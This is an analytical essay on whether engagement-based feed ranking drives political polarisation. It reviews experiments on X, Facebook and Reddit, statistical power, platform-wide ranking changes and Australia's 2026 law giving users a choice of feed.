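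People who move to Mastodon don't automatically take the accounts they follow with them, so they may lose more of ranking's influence than people who change a setting on X. They are partly like people who quit a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. But quitting also removes everything else about a platform, and many migrants rebuild their old networks. Even migrants who don't would keep the opinions they formed on X.

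### Changing which posts people see

A chronological feed can still contain hostile posts, so two teams kept X's ranked feed and used browser extensions to change which posts appeared in it.

Defenders of the ranking explanation often cite the experiment on partisan animosity in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part in three days of ordinary use followed by a week of altered feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the change, about 10.6% of the posts people saw counted as hostile.

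The researchers ran two parallel trials, each with its own control group. In the first, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. People who saw these feeds rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer than their control group did. In the second, the researchers inserted extra hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. This raised exposure by 23%, and people rated the opposing party 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did.

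So at least some animosity changes within a week, even in people who have used a ranked feed for years. This is the best evidence that the effects of exposure aren't all permanent. Only about a quarter of participants said they had noticed any effect on their experience of X, so most were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The two effects are similar in size, which is odd because one treatment removed about 10 posts in every 100, nearly all the hostile ones, while the other added only 2 or 3. The added posts all matched the reader's politics, and perhaps attacks on the other side have more influence than hostility in general. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for fewer hostile posts and from −4.79 to −0.17 for more, so each effect could be nearly zero or nearly twice the estimate.

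The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the later survey found no significant difference in emotions.

#### Five rankers for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to feeds over a longer period and on more platforms. Its analysis covered 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants had either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives.

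The first alternative moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as posts showing liberals on the conservative side of an issue. The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

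Together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other side and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The reduction was statistically significant for only two of the rankers, the one that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that also moved insults and outrage down (0.042 SD), but the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the five rankers' effects from one another.

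Stray and colleagues treat the 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi's team found, but the measures differ. Piccardi's team asked only about the opposing party, whereas the 1.5 is the change in the gap between the two ratings.

There are other reasons to be careful. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, only three of which showed a significant effect. Far fewer people answered the last survey (3,739) than the first (16,823), although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports no effects on answers to the weekly questions inside people's feeds. On the other hand, the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the rankers might have had larger effects if they had worked there too.

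The trial had no chronological group, so it doesn't show whether engagement ranking caused the polarisation that the new rankers reduced. Adding news to someone's feed could make them less hostile even if their hostility came from their family or from television. But it does show that a null result for chronological order doesn't mean every change to ranking will fail to reduce polarisation.

With the alternatives, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

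### What a null result can exclude

A trial can miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Its power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed for 80% power is roughly:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

To detect an effect of d standard deviations (SD) with 80% power at the 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people per group. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes about 390 people per group (15.7 ÷ 0.04), and detecting one of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 (15.7 ÷ 0.0009).

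Researchers need fewer people if they ask the same question before and after the trial, because they can then adjust for how polarised each person already was. If the correlation between the two answers is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 17,400 to about 6,300.

The table shows the smallest effect that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, estimated with these formulas. The estimates assume that Facebook's participants were split evenly, and the correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration.

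| Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect, final answers only | Smallest effect, with earlier answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking off, Facebook | about 11,500 | 0.04 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Ranking off, X | 1,841 and 1,918 | 0.09 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Ranking on, X | 580 and 626 | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Fewer hostile posts, X | about 360 | 0.21 SD | 0.12 SD |
| More hostile posts, X | about 265 | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
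| Five alternative rankers together | about 2,700 and 6,700 | 0.06 SD | 0.04 SD |

The two X rows for switching ranking on and off are slightly too optimistic for affective polarisation, because only about two thirds of participants contributed to that result.

The calculation helps explain why the trials seem to disagree. If the thermometer ratings had an SD of 25 degrees, Piccardi's effects of 2.1 and 2.5 degrees would be about 0.1 SD. Gauthier's trial of switching ranking on could have missed an effect of that size on warmth alone. Judging by the table, the trial of alternative rankers could not reliably detect an effect as small as the 0.027 SD it found. That result may have reached significance partly by luck, and the true effect could well be smaller.

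Only the trials with Meta were large enough to exclude quite small effects. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts their limit at about 0.03 SD. An effect below that limit could still be large relative to the usual rise in affective polarisation in the United States, which has been about 1.1 SD over 40 years, an average of 0.0275 SD a year or about 0.007 SD in three months.

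If engagement ranking caused all of that rise, and switching it off for three months only prevented the next three months' worth, the trial would have needed about 320,000 people per group to detect the resulting effect of 0.007 SD. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect that fades soon after people leave the ranked feed, but it is very weak evidence for or against an effect that builds up over years and then stays.

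Because polarisation rises slowly, small effects also sound impressive when expressed as years of change. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1-degree effect with three years of growing polarisation, and Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-degree effect with about two and a half. Both comparisons are accurate, but someone whose rating of the other party rises from 25 to 27 degrees still dislikes it.

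Cunningham guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what these trials measure, partly because they changed only a few people's feeds for a short time. An undetected effect of 0.03 SD would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, between a quarter and just over half of the 40-year rise in polarisation. But he doubts that social media caused most of that rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before these platforms existed, much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries with the same platforms haven't seen a similar rise.

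## What changes when a whole platform changes its ranking

The trials on Facebook, X and Bluesky changed too few people's feeds to give users a reason to post differently, so the trials couldn't show whether ranking affects what people post.

The part they miss could be large, or it could be nothing. In the audit of X with AI agents, polarising posts made up 18.5% of the For You feed and 14% of the Following feed. Suppose, with an invented figure, that they would make up only 10% of the Following feed if X had never ranked anything, because authors would have learned different habits. The whole effect of ranking would then be 8.5 points:

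18.5 − 10 = (18.5 − 14) + (14 − 10) = 4.5 + 4

A trial that moves a few users to the Following feed measures the 4.5 points that come from the choice of feed, but not the 4 points that come from authors changing what they post. If authors would have written the same posts anyway, the figure of 10 becomes 14 and the trial measures the full effect.

### Whether ranking changes what people write

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking gives some messages more reach, the people who post notice which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone, including readers with chronological feeds. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", roughly in the evolutionary sense. His main subject is misinformation, but the same reasoning applies to political attacks.

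The argument reconciles the null results on Facebook with the shift in opinions on X, since a feed could have little effect on each reader in a few months and still damage the whole platform over years. But neither trial tested this, and Clementson's piece is a commentary, so the support has to come from studies of how people who post behave.

One difficulty is that people who post also learn from their audience. In a comment on the Meta trials, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that audience feedback on people who produce content is by far the largest effect of social media, and he treats it separately from the algorithm. Mastodon users see boosts and favourites too. Ranking is at fault only if it increases the reward for hostility beyond what the audience alone would give.

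Authors could easily learn from ranking that hostile posts get more likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile post gets 12 likes per 1,000 readers and a mild one gets 10. If both reach 1,000 people, the author sees 12 likes against 10 and probably learns nothing. If ranking shows the hostile post to 2,000 people and the mild one still reaches 1,000, the author sees 24 likes against 10.

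The best direct test of whether authors respond to such rewards counts against Clementson's view. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets about divisive subjects, such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment, drew much more engagement than tweets about the subjects voters cared about most, such as the economy and health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about what voters cared about. Even those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to bring them up.

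This seems to be partly because the gains from divisive subjects shrank as candidates discussed them more. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suspect that candidates stick to voters' priorities because they have to answer to voters. Anonymous accounts and websites that depend on clicks don't, so the result may not apply to them. The result also covers the topics of tweets and not their tone, so a tweet explaining a health care bill and one calling the other party murderers over health care would both count as health care.

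#### What to expect from authors on two platforms

People who post on both X and Mastodon can be used to test the supply argument. If authors learn from ranking to attack, they should write more attacks on X than on Mastodon, even about the same subject. The gap should grow over time as people learn what each platform rewards, and it should be widest for authors whose attacks get the most extra reach on X.

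In Bin Zia and colleagues' study, migrants' posts were about half as toxic on Mastodon as on Twitter. This fits the first prediction, though nobody compared posts on the same subject. But the migrants' Mastodon accounts were typically about five weeks old, which is early for a drop of that size if the cause is slow learning. A new audience or a change of subject would have an effect from the first day.

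A change in X's ranking would make a sharper test. If X stopped rewarding angry replies, people who use both X and Mastodon should write milder posts on X while their Mastodon posts stay the same, apart from the few they copy between the two. An author's mood or a heated election would affect both accounts, so a change only on X would point to the ranking.

### Facebook's change in 2018

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 applied to the whole platform. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the pages of local parties in the United States before and after the change. Their data covered Facebook and Twitter from January 2016 to August 2021, so they could compare Republican parties with Democratic ones and Facebook with a platform that hadn't made the change.

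In autumn 2018, local Republican parties began to get substantially more likes, comments and shares on Facebook than local Democratic parties. In the first half of 2019, people shared the Republican posts 1,684,586 times, twice as often as the Democratic ones, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). The Democratic parties had posted more often, so the gap per post was even wider.

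Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Twitter saw no similar rise. If the campaign for the November 2018 midterm elections had simply made Republicans keener to share things, one would expect some increase on Twitter too. But the two platforms have different users, and local Republicans' most enthusiastic supporters may have been mostly on Facebook.

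The rise came several months after Facebook announced the change. The company may have phased the change in, parties may have taken time to adapt, or something else may have caused the rise. Reuning said that without access to the algorithm, the researchers couldn't tell what caused it.

Reuning and his colleagues counted reactions, which don't show whether the parties became more hostile. The supply argument is about what the parties wrote. Someone could test it by checking whether posts on the same pages became angrier after 2018, and whether the parties' tweets did too.

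### Facebook's retreat from news

Meta later moved in the opposite direction, giving news and political content less prominence. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares 40 news organisations with 21 pages that don't publish news, using posts from January 2016 to February 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose. The fall was especially steep for low-quality sources.

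The comparison group shows that people hadn't stopped reacting to Facebook posts in general. It can't rule out that they had lost interest in news, since Trump left office in 2021 and a very busy period for news ended. Reactions rose again when Meta ended the policy in 2025, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. However, Trump also returned to office that January, and the data stop a few weeks later.

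If ranking caused most of a drop this large, Meta changed how much news people saw far more than researchers usually manage in a trial, and did so for everybody over several years. That would be a good opportunity to study whether people came to feel differently about their opponents, but doing so would require data other than reactions to posts.

Some platform-wide changes are too brief to be of much use as evidence. Meta's emergency measures of 2020, which Bagchi and colleagues examined, were in place only around an election, so any effect on people's feelings would be hard to separate from the effect of the campaign.

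### Twitter in February 2023

In February 2023 Elon Musk announced that Twitter was adjusting its ranking, and users soon complained that their feeds were full of his tweets. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compares views of Musk's tweets with views of Joe Biden's. From 13 to 16 February, the running average of Musk's views rose to about four standard deviations above its level in the first week of the month, while Biden's didn't rise.

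To check whether Musk had just written better tweets, the researchers divided the likes on each tweet by its views. A more appealing tweet should get more likes per view. The rate stayed about the same, and so did the rates for other reactions, which suggests that Twitter was showing his tweets to more people. (The test isn't watertight. If the extra viewers were less interested in Musk, the rate should have fallen, so perhaps the tweets were a little more appealing after all.)

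The adjustment had become news by 15 February, and a comparison with Biden's account can't control for that publicity, which is its main limitation. Some people presumably looked at Musk's tweets because they had read that everyone was seeing them. Others wanted to see fewer of them, and use of the hashtag #BlockElon grew more than tenfold. Many who used it stopped retweeting or quoting him.

This was a boost for one account, so it is weak evidence about engagement ranking in general, and Gravino and colleagues didn't measure polarisation. They did check how often words from Musk's tweets appeared in posts about him on other platforms in the following days. Compared with the week before, this rose by 70% on Instagram and 62% on Facebook. The 10% rise on Reddit could easily be chance.

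A change to one platform's ranking can alter what people discuss on another, so a platform that didn't change its ranking may be a poor comparison group. If some of the effect of Facebook's 2018 change spread to Twitter in this way, the difference between the two platforms would understate the full effect.

Milli's team collected their data on Twitter's ranked feed in that same February, so their finding that it showed more hostility may partly apply to a system that engineers were altering at the time.

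### X in July 2026

X's change in the summer of 2026 is closer to what critics of engagement ranking have asked for. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more enraging posts. As Gault quotes him, X responded in July by giving its prediction of replies "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". A predicted reply to a friend therefore counted for much more than a predicted reply to a stranger.

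Bier claims that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gives no comparison group. If he is even roughly right, X has done to everyone on the platform something like what Piccardi's team did to a few hundred people by pushing hostile posts far down their feeds. Ragebait isn't identical to the team's category of hostile posts, but American X users should still have warmed slightly towards their political opponents since July, compared with similar people who don't use X.

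The change would also test the supply argument. Authors who used to reach strangers on X by provoking them should have found that this stopped working and gradually done less of it there, though not on Bluesky or Mastodon. But the midterm election campaign was under way, and campaigns tend to make people angrier on every platform. Comparing each author's X account with their Bluesky or Mastodon account would remove some of that effect, as long as the campaign affected both accounts equally.

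### Laws that change the choice of feed

Companies choose when to change their ranking and rarely announce the details. Laws that regulate ranking could make better natural experiments, because they have public dates and often apply in one country but not its neighbour.

#### The European Union and the Netherlands

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict each person's interests. In the Ukrainian news report *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж*, Сизов (2026) dates the obligation to 2024 and adds that regulators have complained that platforms don't make it easy enough to opt out.

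A feed without profiling needn't be chronological. Facebook could rank posts by number of comments and show everyone the same list. In the model by D'Ignazi and colleagues, this would set personalisation to zero but keep the bonus for engagement. Their simulations suggest this would help, but a study of the European option would mainly test personalisation rather than engagement ranking.

In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to change the timeline settings on Facebook and Instagram, in a dispute over how easily people could choose such a feed and keep it. If the new settings reached only the Netherlands, researchers could usefully compare Dutch users with Dutch-speaking Belgians, who read the same language and many of the same authors. They would need to know when users actually got the settings, which may be quite different from the date of the judgment, particularly after an appeal.

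#### Australia

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). As part of the plan, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want recommended posts in their default feed or only posts from people they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026).

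Under the government's plan, users are asked about algorithmic ranking, and their feed depends on their answer. This isn't quite the opt-in system that some people describe. *Social media laws* (Rintoul) reports that safety advocates and the Greens wanted feeds to be unranked unless users switched that default off, but the government's draft stopped short of this. Most experts would also have preferred an unranked default, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026).

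Nothing has changed in the apps yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care, and the government is still consulting on the rules for feeds. The vote lets the minister decide which services must offer a choice of feed and how that choice works.

Whether those rules also cover the order of posts will determine what researchers can learn from them. GeekRadar points out that a feed limited to followed accounts could still show their posts in any order. Rintoul describes the alternative as chronological, but the Prime Minister's announcement doesn't include that promise. If platforms may rank followed accounts' posts by predicted engagement, Australia will be testing the effect of removing strangers' posts. That effect would still be worth knowing, because strangers' posts were more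 toxic than followed accounts' posts in the Bluesky trial.

The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a recommender too broadly to help. The definition covers any service that can select material using information associated with a person's account and show it to them. That information arguably includes a list of followed accounts, so on a literal reading even Mastodon's home feed would count.

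### Why a changed default tells more than an option

When an unranked feed is only an option in the settings, the people who use it are self-selected. Comparing two countries, or two groups who got the choice at different times, avoids this problem because it includes everyone, whatever they chose. But the averages then include the many people who didn't switch, so any effect on the few who did may be too diluted to detect.

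The dilution is severe. As an invented example, suppose that moving to an unranked feed makes a person rate the opposing party 1 degree warmer, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The table uses the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, with one survey and no earlier answers to adjust for.

| How people get the unranked feed | Extra people who use it | Change in the average rating | People needed per group |
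|---|---|---|---|
| An option in the settings | 3 in 100 | 0.03 degrees | about 10.9 million |
| A question that everyone has to answer | 30 in 100 | 0.3 degrees | about 109,000 |
| A new default | 70 in 100 | 0.7 degrees | about 20,000 |

Two groups of 10.9 million people would include roughly every adult in Australia. If ten times as many people switch, the survey needs only a hundredth as many people, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Measuring the effect of the new default would still take a large survey.

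A researcher who knows how many people switched can then undo the dilution:

effect per switcher = difference in average rating ÷ difference in the share of people who switched

With the question that everyone has to answer, this gives 0.3 ÷ 0.30 = 1 degree. The calculation assumes that the question affects people only by moving them to another feed. The estimate would be cleanest if platforms sent the question to random groups of users a few months apart, so that those who hadn't yet received it could serve as the comparison.

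Asking some users the question earlier than others wouldn't reveal much about how authors respond, because both groups would be reading the same posts. To show that, a study needs many of an author's readers to change feeds at once. An author can ignore the change if 3 in 100 readers switch, but if 70 in 100 do, provoking strangers becomes much less useful and keeping followers matters more.

It also depends on where the readers live. An American commentator with a few Australian followers won't change their posts because of an Australian law, but an Australian member of parliament has mostly Australian readers and might. If the supply argument is right, Australian politicians and local news outlets should change what they post while their counterparts in New Zealand don't, and the American posts that Australians read should change little. If Australians see mostly American posts, their feeds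 could stay fairly hostile under the law even if Clementson is right.

### What to collect before the change

Other changes in Australia could be mistaken for the effect of the feed. The Act that gives people a choice of feed also obliges platforms to reduce harmful material, so moderation may become stricter at the same time. The country's ban on social media for children took effect in December 2025, so data from before then describe a different set of users. A comparison with New Zealand can't correct for either change. Researchers could partly separate moderation from ranking by recording both of a platform's feeds, because stricter moderation should reduce harmful material in both, while the choice of feed only changes which one people read.

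Researchers need to start recording well before the notices go out. Surveys should ask the same people in both countries how warmly they feel towards each main party, which feed they use and which accounts they follow. The accounts they follow matter because people on X kept following the activists they had found through the ranked feed. Researchers should also archive posts as they appear, on ranked and unranked platforms, because people delete posts and companies withdraw access.

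The September draft would make some of this easier. It would let the government set up schemes requiring platforms to give data to approved researchers at Australian universities, and would let those researchers run accounts under false identities, much as the audit with AI agents did on X. Platforms would also have to write a risk assessment before any change that could create new risks, and keep it for at least six years. Dated records like these would have settled much of the uncertainty about Facebook in 2018. However, platforms would have to give them only to the regulator, on request, unless it ordered them to publish.

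Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. A repeal would give researchers a second experiment, in reverse. If Australians cooled towards their political opponents again after the recommendations came back, it would be hard to attribute that to an existing trend. But researchers couldn't detect such a trend from a single survey in 2027, so they need at least two or three rounds of surveys before the feeds change.
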